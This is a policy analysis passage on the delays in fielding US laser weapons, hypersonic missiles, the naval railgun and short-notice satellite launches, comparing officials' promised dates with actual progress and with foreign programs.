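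The September contract with AeroVironment is for a 30-kilowatt version of LOCUST, the X3. The Army's earlier laser contracts covered one or two systems at a time (Roaten, in *AV wins US Army E-HEL contract*). The Army wants soldiers to maintain the new laser themselves by swapping parts, and the laser's design does not depend on a particular vehicle. Both features address the complaints about the Stryker laser.

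A week later Dodd said his office meant to field critical technologies, including lasers, within 24 months, and the Army would follow the same timeline for the Joint Laser Weapon System. Over six months, the deadline had moved from March 2029 to September 2028, although the new goal did not mention scale. Research on the Joint Laser Weapon System is due to run through fiscal year 2031. If troops have the system by September 2028, it will probably be a prototype, which would count as first deployment, not fielding.

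The LOCUST X3 dates are more credible because they are less ambitious. *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that the first system is due between July and September 2027. Brigadier General Guy Yelverton, who oversees the program, hopes to give it to soldiers in December 2027 or January 2028, or by spring 2028 at the latest. The Army would like to keep the first system for testing and training, but its chief laser engineer, Kirk Williams, doubts that it can, because working counter-drone weapons tend to "get deployed somewhere".

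This contract alone is unlikely to meet the 36-month promise. It spreads 26 lasers over five years, and if deliveries start in late summer 2027 and continue at an even pace, the Army will have about ten by March 2029. Garrity says the factory can already build more than 20 LOCUSTs a year, so production capacity is not the obstacle. To meet the promise, the Army would have to speed up its orders, or the other services would have to place their own.

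### Iron Beam and DragonFire

Israel has stronger reasons than any American service to field lasers quickly, and it has used them in combat. In autumn 2024 its forces shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones with laser systems related to Iron Beam, its main laser for air defense. In September 2025 the Defense Ministry declared Iron Beam operational and said batteries would spread across the country within months, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*.

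The Israeli military received one Iron Beam laser system in December 2025. Early in 2026 Yuval Steinitz, the chairman of its manufacturer, Rafael, estimated that it would be usable within several days. In March the military admitted that it was not using the laser regularly against Iran, and in May the air force said it would need 14 batteries to make a significant difference. In August *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but 'game-changing' laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) quoted a senior defense official as saying that the single system was still not operational. The defense ministry had ordered no more. In November the Jerusalem Post's sources expected the lasers to be better integrated by the end of the year and reported good progress in building others.

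The air force treats Iron Beam as a working weapon that Israel has too few of, which is hard to reconcile with the defense official's account that it does not yet work in service. Rafael's own officials support the defense official, since they told Zomer that the system needed adjustments.

Britain has promised less. DragonFire, a laser in the 50-kilowatt class, first fired at aerial targets at high power in January 2024, according to Army Recognition. That April the government said Royal Navy ships would carry it by 2027 (Sprenger 2024, *British Navy ships to carry drone-zapping lasers by 2027*), five years earlier than planned. It later signed a £316 million contract to equip two Type 45 destroyers, the first before the end of 2027 (JED, *UK Contracts MBDA for DragonFire MDC High Energy Laser Weapon*). The same money would buy about 1,000 missiles at £300,000 each, though the contract also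 pays for engineering that later ships could use.

In July 2026 a British official did not confirm the 2027 date for putting DragonFire on a Type 45 destroyer (Thomas 2026, *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers*), but in November it was still the plan (Servaes 2026, *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon*). If the Royal Navy keeps to it, DragonFire will go from demonstration to first ship in just under four years. One equipped destroyer would be only a first deployment, so the lag to fielding will be longer.

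### How long the wait has been

The time to field American lasers that shoot down drones depends heavily on which events mark the start and the end. The table starts with the Army's tests in late 2013, although the Navy may have hit drones with an electric laser earlier.

| From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, late 2013 | First deployment, on USS Ponce in 2014 | About 1 |
| Demonstration, late 2013 | Fielding, December 2027 to spring 2028 if the Army is on time | 14 or more |
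| Demonstration, late 2013 | Fielding at scale, March 2029 if Dodd is right | More than 15 |
| Start of the current Army program, July 2024 | Fielding, on the same Army schedule | About 3.5 |
| First drone shot down by any laser, 1973 | Fielding, on the same Army schedule | About 54 |

Every row except the first relies on an official's forecast, so as of December 2026 the fielding of these lasers is still unresolved, with a lag of about 13 years so far. The fielding dates are for the first laser soldiers receive, and equipping a full unit will probably take longer.

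The lag would be 10 years if fielding were dated to 2023, when the Fort Sill unit received its four Strykers, but those were prototypes that the Army tested abroad and then rejected. Lasers for clearing explosives are further along. The Air Force has 29 vehicles on order that carry a 3-kilowatt laser descended from Zeus. That laser is arguably the first American laser weapon in sustained production, according to Laser Wars.

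### Did cheap drones end the wait?

Many officials and companies now credit drones with getting lasers into the field. They argue that lasers had been good enough for years, but the military bought them only when it was firing million-dollar missiles at cheap drones. The power figures support this, since the laser on USS Ponce in 2014 produced 30 kilowatts, the same as the LOCUST X3. Drones are also slow and thin-skinned, which makes them better targets for lasers than the ballistic missiles engineers had aimed at for decades.

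But a modern laser of equal power can have more effect, because modern combining methods put more of its light into the spot than six separate beams can. The cost argument is also old. In 2014 Morrison contrasted $1 shots with drones that cost as little as $50,000, yet no service placed a large order. Supporters of the drone explanation can reply that the threat was still small then, and that cost arguments have little force until the missiles start to run out.

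The Stryker trials are harder for them to explain. In 2024 the Army needed to protect troops in the Middle East from drones and had four lasers there, but it still decided against a purchase because the lasers were unreliable.

The Iran war did not produce the September contract either. The Army announced the program in July 2024. Its draft request to industry in January 2026, before the Iranian attacks, planned for up to 24 lasers beyond the first two, for a total of 26, the number it ordered in September. The war may have sped up the signing, but it did not enlarge the order. Its influence is clearer in the promises made in 2026, which Dodd and Michael tied to drone attacks and to Iran.

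The drone threat was probably necessary for fielding electric lasers, because no service would otherwise have wanted a 30-kilowatt laser with a range of a few kilometers, but it was not sufficient. Israel faced thousands of drones and rockets and shot some down with lasers in 2024, yet it still had no working Iron Beam in August 2026. In December 2026, after years of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine, INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* cited a report that a Ukrainian laser had shot down a jet-powered attack drone for the first time.

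## Hypersonic missiles

Weak demand held back American lasers for years, but hypersonic missiles were late despite strong support. These missiles fly at five times the speed of sound (Mach 5) or faster and can change course in flight. They have had strong support since 2018, when the Pentagon's defense strategy listed them among the technologies it needed to win future wars. In October 2021 the Army promised to finish fielding its first battery, called Dark Eagle, by the end of fiscal 2023 (September 30, 2023). The general in charge announced that the battery was complete in November 2026.

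### Gliders and cruise missiles

Long-range ballistic missiles have flown faster than Mach 5 since the 1950s, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the new hypersonic gliders are no faster than a ballistic warhead. A ballistic warhead coasts along a curve that a defender can calculate early, although a few older ones, such as that of the American Pershing II missile of the 1980s, could steer during their final dive. The new weapons can maneuver for most of the flight, so a defender learns late where they are going.

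The two main types of hypersonic missile are boost-glide missiles and hypersonic cruise missiles. In a boost-glide missile, a rocket accelerates an unpowered glide vehicle to high speed and releases it, and the vehicle glides to its target through the upper atmosphere. A hypersonic cruise missile is powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it faster than sound. A scramjet works only at high speed, so a rocket has to accelerate the missile first. Because the scramjet takes its oxygen from the air, the missile can be smaller than a glider and its booster, and more kinds of aircraft can carry it.

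### Why maneuvering above Mach 5 is hard

Air that piles up against a missile's nose turns its energy of motion into heat, so its temperature rises in proportion to the square of the missile's speed. The standard formula for the air temperature at the nose is *T* × (1 + 0.2*M*²), where *T* is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and *M* is the Mach number. High in the atmosphere *T* is about 220 kelvins, so at Mach 5 the air at the nose reaches about 1,320 kelvins (1,050°C).

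A ballistic warhead gets extremely hot only briefly, as it falls through the atmosphere. A glider has to withstand the heat for many minutes while keeping the shape that gives it lift, and its electronics have to keep working behind the heat shield. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (January 2023) named heat as the fundamental remaining challenge.

Steering is difficult because the missile covers at least 1.5 kilometers every second. A glider flying at Mach 10, or about 3 kilometers per second, and turning with three times the force of gravity follows an arc with a radius of about 300 kilometers, so it has to begin its corrections early. Every turn also slows the glider, and without an engine it cannot regain the lost speed.

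American hypersonic missiles must also be precise, because they carry no nuclear warhead. The physicist James Acton, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), estimated that a nuclear glider would still be effective if it were 10 or even 100 times less accurate than a conventional one.

Engineers can settle these problems only with flight tests. In 2014 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, found that no American ground facility could reproduce the full heat and air pressure of a long flight above Mach 8. Flight tests need thousands of kilometers of empty ocean or land, and the Pentagon's test office reported that a shortage of flight corridors, target areas and support equipment repeatedly disrupted at least one program's schedule. New corridors over American land could open in 2029 if regulators approve them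 at the usual pace.

### The early flights

Between 2010 and 2014, American researchers flew three experimental vehicles.

| Vehicle | Type | Results |
|---|---|---|
| HTV-2 (DARPA) | Glider, up to Mach 20 | April 2010: controllers lost contact after about nine minutes. August 2011: the same, after about three minutes of stable gliding |
| X-51A (Air Force) | Scramjet | May 2010: nearly Mach 5, but a shorter flight than planned. June 2011 and August 2012: failures. May 2013: Mach 5.1 until the fuel ran out |
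| Advanced Hypersonic Weapon (Army) | Glider | November 2011: flew about 3,700 kilometers from Hawaii to its target in the Marshall Islands. August 2014: controllers destroyed the rocket seconds after launch |

The Army's flight of November 17, 2011, is the best date for the first demonstration. DARPA's investigators concluded that the HTV-2 lost more of its skin to heat on its second flight than they had expected. The X-51A showed that its engine worked, but it was not a weapon and had no target. Dark Eagle's glide body also comes from a design by the Army and Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia had flown a maneuvering glide vehicle by the mid-1980s, and counting from that vehicle would add about 25 years to the lag.

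### Dark Eagle

For more than six years after the 2011 flight, no service had a program to field the glider. In June 2018 the Pentagon told the Navy to lead development of a common glide body for all the services. The Army would launch it from trucks and the Navy from ships and submarines. Army Recognition (2026) counts more than $12 billion in program funding since 2018. The Army dates its work from "a blank piece of paper in March 2019".

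A Dark Eagle battery has a command post and four trailer-mounted launchers, which carry two missiles each. The missile's reported range is 1,725 miles (about 2,775 kilometers). In early October 2021 the Army announced that it had delivered the first battery's equipment to soldiers in Washington state two days ahead of its deadline. The delivery included no missiles. According to Defense News' *'Dark Eagle' has landed* (2021), Robert Strider, who ran the Army's hypersonic project office, said that fielding would be complete in fiscal 2023 but declined to say when the missiles would arrive, citing security.

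Two weeks later, a booster rocket failed in a test before the glide body could separate. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026) reports that the complete missile failed on its first flight in June 2022. The services planned further launches for March and September 2023, but failed preflight checks stopped both. The original deadline passed without a successful flight of the complete missile, although the Army had reported that the glide body alone struck within six inches of its target in a March 2020 test.

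Both the missile and the launcher had faults. The Army spent the first half of 2024 testing components and ground equipment. In June, the services tested the missile without the launcher, firing it from a fixed stand in Hawaii, and it reached the Marshall Islands. On December 12, the Army fired one from its own launcher in Florida, using the battery's command post, and that flight also succeeded.

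By then production had become the main cause of delay. The Army and Navy had stopped building missiles until one worked, and the factory could not restart quickly. European Security & Defence cites a GAO estimate that a full set of eight would take 11 months. Even if Lockheed Martin had restarted on the day of the December test, it would have finished in about November 2025, but the Army promised to deliver Dark Eagle to its first unit by September. GAO found in 2026 that the stops and starts also prevented the contractor from keeping the same workers in the same jobs between production runs. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Deploys First Battery of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missiles* (2026) reports that GAO also found weaknesses in manufacturing standards and quality control.

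After the Army missed the September deadline, Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who oversees its missile programs, told Defense News (2025) that the battery would have all its missiles by the end of December. On December 17 the Army told Bloomberg that deliveries were on schedule. In January 2026 it said that fielding had begun in December and would finish in "early 2026", according to DefenseScoop's *Army expects to complete fielding of Dark Eagle hypersonic missile*. On March 18 Lozano said the battery was "within a few weeks" of being fully equipped (Bloomberg Government's *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026)). Two days later an Army official said that the battery would soon receive its first operational missiles, so the fielding that began in December had not included any.

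On November 19, 2026, Lozano told reporters that the Dark Eagle hypersonic missile was "fully fielded" and "ready to go." Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* reports that he expects fielding of the second and third batteries to go faster.

The table compares the Army's promises with that date. In it, "fiscal 2023" means the last day of that fiscal year and "a few weeks" means four weeks.

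| Date of promise | Fielding promised by | Years promised | Years taken | Slip ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019, start of the Army's work | September 2023 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| October 2021 | September 2023 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| About December 2024 | September 2025 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| October 2025 | December 2025 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| March 2026 | April 2026 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 9 |

Strider's promise of October 2021, the first by a named official, was missed by a little over three years, a slip ratio of 2.6. The ratios rise in the last two rows mainly because the promised periods were short. Lozano's March forecast may have been right, since the last missile could have arrived well before November. In GAO's July assessment, the Army mentioned an "already fielded battery", though it may have meant only the launchers and command post. If deliveries finished in April 2026, the ratio for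 October 2021 falls to 2.3.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) made a more accurate forecast than the Army. In August 2025, when the Army's deadline was still September, CRS wrote that the United States was unlikely to field an operational hypersonic weapon before fiscal 2027. Lozano made his statement seven weeks into that fiscal year.

### Fielded but not proven

If Lozano's statement is accurate, the Army has fielded Dark Eagle, but the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) still has to determine whether the weapon would work in a war. DOT&E's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*, which covers fiscal 2025, found too little data to judge whether the system was effective, suitable for soldiers to operate and maintain, or able to survive enemy action. The office did not expect to have enough data until operational tests end, between January and March 2027.

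Basic evidence is missing. The Navy's sled and flight tests in fiscal 2024 did not use realistic targets, so they did not directly show how much damage the weapon does. Planners therefore cannot tell how many missiles a target needs, and DOT&E warned that they might fire too many. A battery has only eight missiles, at about $41 million each. The Army had also not yet tested how the system would perform under cyberattack, jamming or enemy fire. GAO found that soldiers had such a small part in the December 2024 test that the program got no feedback from them for its design updates.

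By spring 2026 the Army and Navy had publicly reported only five launches of the complete missile, a failure followed by four successes. That is too few to rule out a fairly unreliable weapon, because a missile that worked 70 percent of the time would still have about a one in four chance of succeeding four times in a row.

The Army can answer that it never promised a finished product. In 2021 Strider said the goal was a safe prototype that soldiers could use and that might lead to a program of record. Soldiers learn from such a prototype, and an enemy has to plan for the missiles without knowing how well they work. The test office's report is also older than Lozano's statement, and the Army planned to begin an operational assessment in summer 2026. But the office will classify its report on that assessment, so the public may not learn the result.

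### How long it took

Lozano's statement came 15 years, almost to the day, after the November 2011 demonstration and 8.4 years after the Pentagon's June 2018 decision. The second interval is shorter than the roughly 12 years GAO reports for an ordinary major program. If the launchers delivered in 2021 counted as fielding, the lag from the Army's start in March 2019 would be only two and a half years.

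The 15 years fall into three parts. For the first 6.6 years, the Pentagon had a glider that had worked once but no program to field it. Developers then took 6.5 years to fly the complete missile from an Army launcher, and building and delivering a battery's worth took up to 1.9 more years. Money and attention from 2018 onward could shorten only the last two parts. The 2021 promise was based on the assumption that the test flights would go well.

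### The Air Force and the Navy

In July 2024 GAO counted six American efforts to develop offensive hypersonic weapons, all of which prioritized quick delivery. Dark Eagle was the first to equip a unit.

The Air Force's leading candidate was the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW), a glider with a range of about 1,000 miles that a B-52 bomber would carry. In 2020 the Air Force cancelled a second missile, which would have used the common glide body, to pay for ARRW. ARRW failed three times, succeeded in three flights in 2022 and failed again in March 2023. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he was "more committed" to a different missile. The Air Force flew ARRW for the last time in March 2024 and would not discuss the result. It then stopped requesting development money, but for fiscal 2026 it asked for $387 million to buy an undisclosed number, so a weapon that seemed finished in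 2024 could still reach the field.

Kendall preferred the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM), a scramjet weapon that the Air Force started in fiscal 2022. A B-52 might carry 20 or more of them, compared with four ARRWs. In 2025, the Air Force planned to continue development through fiscal 2029. More than 13 years after the X-51A's successful flight in May 2013, the United States has not fielded a scramjet missile.

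The Navy, which stopped work on its railgun in 2021 partly to pay for hypersonic missiles, leads the design of the missile it shares with the Army but will field it after the Army does. In April 2025 it tested the cold-gas launch it needs at sea, which pushes the missile clear of the ship before the booster ignites. It plans to put the missile on a Zumwalt-class destroyer in 2027. A live firing from the ship is also due that year, about two years later than planned. Navy officials once hoped for a limited capability on Ohio-class submarines as early as 2025, but the budget no longer includes that plan, and GAO now puts fielding on Virginia-class submarines in the early 2030s. The main risk to the destroyer's schedule is a shortage of test missiles, which come from the same troubled production line as the Army's.

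### Russia and China

Russia and China appear to have fielded hypersonic missiles years earlier. The table uses dates from the Congressional Research Service, which relies partly on Russian state media and American intelligence assessments.

| Missile | Early test | Reported in service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard, Russian glider on a long-range missile | First reported success, 2016 | December 2019 | 3 to 4 |
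| DF-ZF, Chinese glider on the DF-17 missile | First known test, 2014 | 2020 | About 6 |
| Tsirkon, Russian ship-launched cruise missile | First launch from a frigate, January 2020 | January 2023 | 3 |
| Dark Eagle | First success of the Army's glider, November 2011 | November 2026 | 15 |

The Russian figures are probably too short. Russia had researched hypersonic weapons since the 1980s, and Russian media had reported more than ten Tsirkon test launches by the end of 2018. Avangard entered service with two missiles, and because it carries a nuclear warhead, it needs far less accuracy than Dark Eagle.

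Russia and China also have no public counterpart to GAO or the test office, so outsiders cannot check whether a missile in service works as announced. Avangard had three reported successes and one failure when Russia declared it operational. The US Army's standard of proof was not clearly stricter, since it declared Dark Eagle fielded before the test office could judge it.

Requiring less proof of effectiveness would have saved the Americans little time, because Dark Eagle's 15 years were spent waiting for a program, getting the missile to fly and building it. China's steadier effort better explains its advantage. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, said in 2018 that China had conducted 20 times as many hypersonic tests as the United States. The American glider that first flew in 2011 was not tested again until 2014, the year China began a series of at least nine DF-ZF flights.

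Delays also occur outside the Pentagon. India planned to field BrahMos II, a hypersonic cruise missile it is developing with Russia, in 2017, but by 2025 news reports gave dates between 2025 and 2028.

Unlike the United States, Russia has also fired these weapons in a war. It has used Tsirkon against Ukraine since February 2024, and before that it used Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that can maneuver but is neither a glider nor a scramjet missile. Combat has not supported the claim that such missiles are unstoppable. In May 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that Ukraine had shot down a Kinzhal with a Patriot, an air defense system the US Army first fielded in the 1980s.

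## The naval railgun

A railgun is a cannon that uses electricity instead of gunpowder. The Navy worked on one for 16 years and spent about $500 million without firing it at sea. It halted the program in 2021, partly to pay for the hypersonic missile it shares with the Army. The railgun returned in December 2025 in the plans for a new battleship, which Congress has so far been reluctant to fund.

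### How a railgun works

Two parallel metal rails run the length of the barrel. A piece of metal called the armature sits between them, behind the projectile, and slides along both. When the gun fires, current flows up one rail, across the armature and back down the other. The current in the rails creates a magnetic field between them, which pushes the armature and the projectile toward the muzzle.

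The force is ½*L′I*², where *I* is the current and *L′* depends on the shape and spacing of the rails and is typically half a microhenry per meter. Doubling the current quadruples the force, so designers use very large currents.

The Navy wanted each shot to leave the barrel with 32 megajoules of energy. One megajoule is about the energy of a one-ton car moving at 100 miles per hour. Reaching 32 megajoules over a 10-meter barrel takes an average force of 3.2 million newtons, which requires a current of about 3.6 million amperes.

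At a given muzzle energy, a projectile's speed depends on the mass launched. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2020) cites the manufacturer, BAE Systems, for a projectile weighing 28 pounds, or 40 pounds (18.1 kilograms) with the parts that carry it down the barrel. Energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so at 32 megajoules the speed is √(2 × 32,000,000 / 18.1), or about 1,880 meters per second (Mach 5.5, or 4,200 miles per hour). The Navy advertised 4,500 to 5,600 miles per hour, and reaching the higher figure at 32 megajoules would require a package of only about 10 kilograms.

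At ten shots a minute, the gun gives its projectiles an average of 5.3 megawatts. If it turned a third of its electricity into motion, it would need 16 megawatts, and the ship would have to remove the other two-thirds as heat.

A railgun projectile takes some 3,000 megawatts for the hundredth of a second or so that it is in the barrel. No ship's generators could supply that much power, so the ship has to store the energy in capacitors between shots. In 2017 the Navy's researchers reported capacitors that held just over 1 megajoule per cubic meter. If a third of the stored energy reached the projectile, a 32-megajoule shot would need nearly 100 cubic meters of these capacitors, enough to fill about one and a half long shipping containers.

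### The Navy's program, 2005 to 2021

The Navy started the program in 2005 to support Marines ashore with long-range gunfire, and later decided that a railgun might also shoot down missiles. In January 2008 its engineers in Dahlgren, Virginia, set a record with a shot of about 10.6 megajoules. In December 2010 they reached 33 megajoules, slightly more than the Navy's goal. But these were laboratory shots with simple metal slugs, and the engineers had yet to build a gun that could fire repeatedly or a guided projectile that could survive the launch.

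BAE Systems and General Atomics then each built a prototype, which the Navy began evaluating in 2012. The prototypes could fire at 20 to 32 megajoules, enough to send a projectile 50 to 100 nautical miles. In November 2016 the Navy fired the first railgun shot at a new range in Dahlgren, where the projectile could fly some distance.

The Navy's main forecasts in these years concerned tests, and the most important ones failed.

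| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The Navy will fire a railgun from a ship in 2016 | It never did |
| February 2017 | Companies will compete again before the program enters full development | The program never got that far |
| July 2017 | The gun will fire ten 32-megajoule shots a minute in 2018, and engineers will show its longest barrel life in 2019 | In March 2018 the Navy had reached only lower rates and shorter ranges, and it announced no later success |

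Tom Boucher, the program officer who made the July 2017 forecast, allowed a little over two years for the whole list. More than nine years have passed, so the forecast's slip ratio is above 4 and still rising.

Admiral John Richardson, then the head of the Navy, told Congress in March 2018 that the service was "fully invested in railgun". But for fiscal 2021 the Navy requested only $9.5 million for the program and planned no funding for the following four years. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2021) reports that the Navy proposed suspending the program in its next budget.

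### Why the Navy stopped

The rails wore out too fast. The armature slides against them at several times the speed of sound while carrying millions of amperes. Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Revives Electromagnetic Railgun Research* reports that early tests damaged the rails and armatures so badly that engineers often had to replace major parts. A worn barrel loses range and accuracy and can be dangerous to fire. At ten shots a minute, a barrel that lasted 500 shots would wear out after 50 minutes of firing.

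Firing slowly would have given the crew time to cool the gun and recharge the capacitors, but a slow gun is of little use against a salvo of missiles. BAE's own figures made the railgun the slowest of the guns that could fire its projectile:

| Gun | Range in nautical miles | Shots per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5-inch gun on cruisers and destroyers | More than 40 or 50, depending on the model | 20 |
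| 155-millimeter gun on Zumwalt-class destroyers | More than 70 | 10 |
| Railgun | More than 100 | 6 |

The table also shows the most awkward argument against the railgun, which is that ordinary guns could fire its projectile. The Navy realized this while developing the projectile. The 5-inch gun gave it at most half the railgun's range, but the Navy already had one on every destroyer and two on every cruiser. In 2018 the projectile cost about $85,000, far less than an air defense missile. However, the Navy suspended the projectile in the same budget as the railgun, so it did not simply replace the railgun with a cheaper way to fire it.

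Few ships could have powered a railgun, so without a new class of ship the Navy would have had almost nowhere to install even a finished one. A Zumwalt destroyer can generate about 78 megawatts for its engines and weapons together, and could spare 16 megawatts. The more numerous Arleigh Burke destroyers drive their propellers directly from gas turbines, and the generators on the newer ones supply roughly 9 to 12 megawatts for everything else. The Navy bought only three Zumwalts and is now converting them to carry hypersonic missiles, according to Naval News' *Landmark U.S. budget request includes $65.8 Billion for Navy shipbuilding*.

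The railgun competed with missiles for funding and for its mission. To support Marines ashore, a ship with a railgun would have to come within about 100 nautical miles (185 kilometers) of its targets. The Congressional Research Service noted a growing concern that surface ships might have to stay out of waters that Chinese missiles could reach. Dark Eagle, the Army's version of the shared missile, has a reported range 15 times that of the railgun.

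Railgun supporters could fairly argue that the Navy never paid for a serious attempt. It spent half a billion dollars over 16 years, or about $31 million a year, while Dark Eagle has received more than $12 billion since 2018. More money might have produced better rails and a faster rate of fire, but the Navy would still have had too few ships with enough power unless it had also changed its shipbuilding plans. The gun was not ready by 2021 because of wear and its slow firing rate, and the Navy did not wait for it because suitable ships were scarce and missiles were appealing.

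### White Sands and the battleship

The Navy kept the gun. It had moved the BAE prototype to White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in 2019, and in 2021 it said it would preserve the hardware for "potential future use". Navy engineers fired it there over three days in February 2025. TWZ's *Railgun Being Fired By U.S. Navy Again After Abandoning It For Years* reports that they were collecting data on high-velocity firing for the Pentagon's Joint Hypersonics Transition Office, which helps turn hypersonic research into weapons. The office may have wanted the gun only to launch objects at very high speed. Army Recognition also concluded that the tests were not a full revival of the program.

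Ten months later, President Trump announced a new class of battleship, the first since the Second World War. The U.S. Navy's *President Trump Announces New Battleship* (2025) does not mention a railgun, but the Navy's concept graphic includes one. Naval News' *GA Examining Role of Railguns on Trump-class Battleships* gives the railgun's energy as 32 megajoules, which was the old program's goal.

A ship of more than 35,000 tons could solve the problems of power and space, but not of barrel wear. Nick Bucci, a vice president at General Atomics, told Naval News that his company had "probably" solved whatever problems skeptics had in mind, partly through its work on electromagnetic catapults for aircraft carriers. The catapults store and release large amounts of energy quickly, as a railgun must, but they offer little evidence about barrel wear because they launch aircraft at a small fraction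 of a railgun's speed and do not pass current through a sliding contact. Bucci also said the company was still waiting to learn what the Navy wanted the gun to do.

The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Guided Missile Battleship (BBG[X]) Program* (2026) estimated in January that a first ship bought in the early 2030s could enter service in the late 2030s or around 2040. It asked whether the railgun would be mature enough by the early 2030s for the Navy to include it. The Navy then brought the purchase forward. Defense Daily's *Navy Pushes Billions To Buy First Battleship In 2028 With Aggressive Schedule* reports a plan to spend $16.97 billion on the first ship in fiscal 2028. Barrett's *Trump-class battleship program will cost $275 billion, CBO report says* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the first ship at $23.4 billion and the whole program at $275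 billion.

Members of both parties have resisted the plan. The administration asked for $1 billion in fiscal 2027 to start buying parts. The House's defense policy bill would allow the money but bar the Navy from ordering the first ship until its secretary confirmed that the planned weapons had reached a high enough technology readiness level, Roll Call reported. The railgun has never been fired from an American ship, so it would probably fall short of level 7, which GAO treats as mature. The Senate's version of the bill would authorize none of the money. In August, Senate appropriators also left the $1 billion out of a stopgap spending bill, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

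The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections worsened the ship's prospects. Chen (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, relayed American reports that a draft Senate spending bill would leave the ship only about $80 million for design work. The White House again asked for battleship money in the next stopgap bill, which Congress must pass by December 11 unless it agrees on full-year budgets (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). As of December 5, 2026, the ship had no final design or construction contract.

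### Japan and China

Japan has gone further at sea than the United States. In the summer of 2025 a Japanese test ship fired a railgun at another vessel and damaged it. TWZ calls this the first known case of a ship firing a railgun at a real target vessel. Japan's defense procurement agency has reported that a barrel survived at least 120 shots at about 2,000 meters per second.

That is faster than the American example above, but the Japanese projectile weighs only about 320 grams. Its muzzle energy is about 0.64 megajoules, one-fiftieth of the US Navy's 32-megajoule goal. A barrel life of 120 shots at that energy is little evidence of how long a barrel would last at 32 megajoules, and even 120 shots would take only 12 minutes at the firing rate the US Navy wanted. Japanese officials met the US Navy in 2024 to discuss using the earlier American work.

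Much less is known about China. In early 2018 photographs showed a large turret on a Chinese amphibious ship, and observers speculated that it held a prototype railgun. Richardson said the US Navy was "very conscious" of the reports. The status of the Chinese gun is now unclear, so it cannot be used to measure how long a railgun takes to reach the field.

### How to count a revived program

The American railgun can look like a failure, a very slow technology or a new one, depending on when the count begins and ends.

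| What is counted | Start | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Navy's original program | 2005 | Ended after 16 years, with nothing fielded |
| The technology, from the record shot | December 2010 | Not fielded after 16 years |
| The battleship's railgun | December 2025 | Not fielded after 1 year |

Strictly, the American lag has not begun, because no public test has shown a US railgun hitting a ship, a missile or a target ashore, which is its main purpose. Using the 2010 shot as a substitute starting point favors the critics. Japan's 2025 test meets the definition, and counting from it, the lag for naval railguns would be little more than a year so far.

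Restarting the count in December 2025 would make the wait for a railgun look too short. If the battleship entered service in 2040 with a working railgun, the wait would be about 14 years from that date, not much longer than for an ordinary major program, but 35 years from 2005. A forecast made in 2005 of when American warships would have railguns would have had to cover all 35 years, including those when nobody was working on them.

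An estimate of when a weapon will arrive should include the idle years, because pauses are a common reason that weapons arrive late. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out when estimating the work needed to build a railgun. A pause in funding does not show how hard the engineering is, and the new gun may come from a different company and share few parts with the old one.

It is fairest to record the Navy's program as ended in 2021 and the technology as an open case, and to score the battleship's dates as new forecasts. The program should count as revived only when Congress pays for a railgun that the Navy intends to put on a ship. Neither the White Sands firings nor a concept drawing meets that test. Without such a rule, supporters could keep any failed weapon off the list of failures by including it in the next ship's plans.

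## Launching satellites on short notice

Since the early 2000s, the United States has several times restarted its efforts to launch a satellite within hours or days of an order, usually with a new office or program. In June 2026, Rocket Lab launched a satellite for the Space Force 16 hours and 42 minutes after receiving the order. The Space Force has carried out two launches at about a day's notice, but no unit is known to keep a rocket and a satellite ready for an emergency.

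The military could use a short-notice launch to replace a satellite that an enemy had destroyed, or to give commanders extra coverage of a new war. The Space Force also wants to launch satellites that can approach and inspect a suspicious object in orbit.

### Why launches take months or years

GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2015) reports that the rockets the Pentagon had long relied on for its satellites typically took two years from order to launch, or three for the heaviest. Part of that time goes into building the rocket. Engineers must also confirm that the satellite can survive the vibration of that particular rocket. They then test and fuel the satellite and attach it to the rocket, which normally takes weeks or months.

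Other work depends on the orbit. A new orbit means a new flight path, so safety officials have to work out where debris would fall if the rocket broke up, then keep ships and aircraft away. The satellite's operators need a radio frequency, and a private launch company needs a government license. Even a finished rocket may have to wait on the pad, because it can reach most orbits only when the Earth's rotation carries the launch site under the orbit's path, which happens once or twice a day.

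### A satellite without a rocket

In a 2002 "mission needs statement", the U.S. Air Force set out its requirement for a launch system that could reach orbit within hours of a call. That December the Pentagon told the Air Force and DARPA to set up a joint program, named FALCON. According to GAO's *Space Acquisitions* (2006), DARPA expected a rocket that could put 1,000 pounds into low orbit for less than $5 million and fly 20 times a year.

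The Pentagon meanwhile began building small, cheap satellites called TacSats for commanders in the field. The Naval Research Laboratory finished TacSat-1 in May 2004, after 12 months of work. It cost about $9.3 million, not counting some $5 million of surplus hardware. The laboratory adapted parts from drones and other aircraft. The satellite had to last only a year, so the engineers could leave out much of the usual radiation protection and backup equipment.

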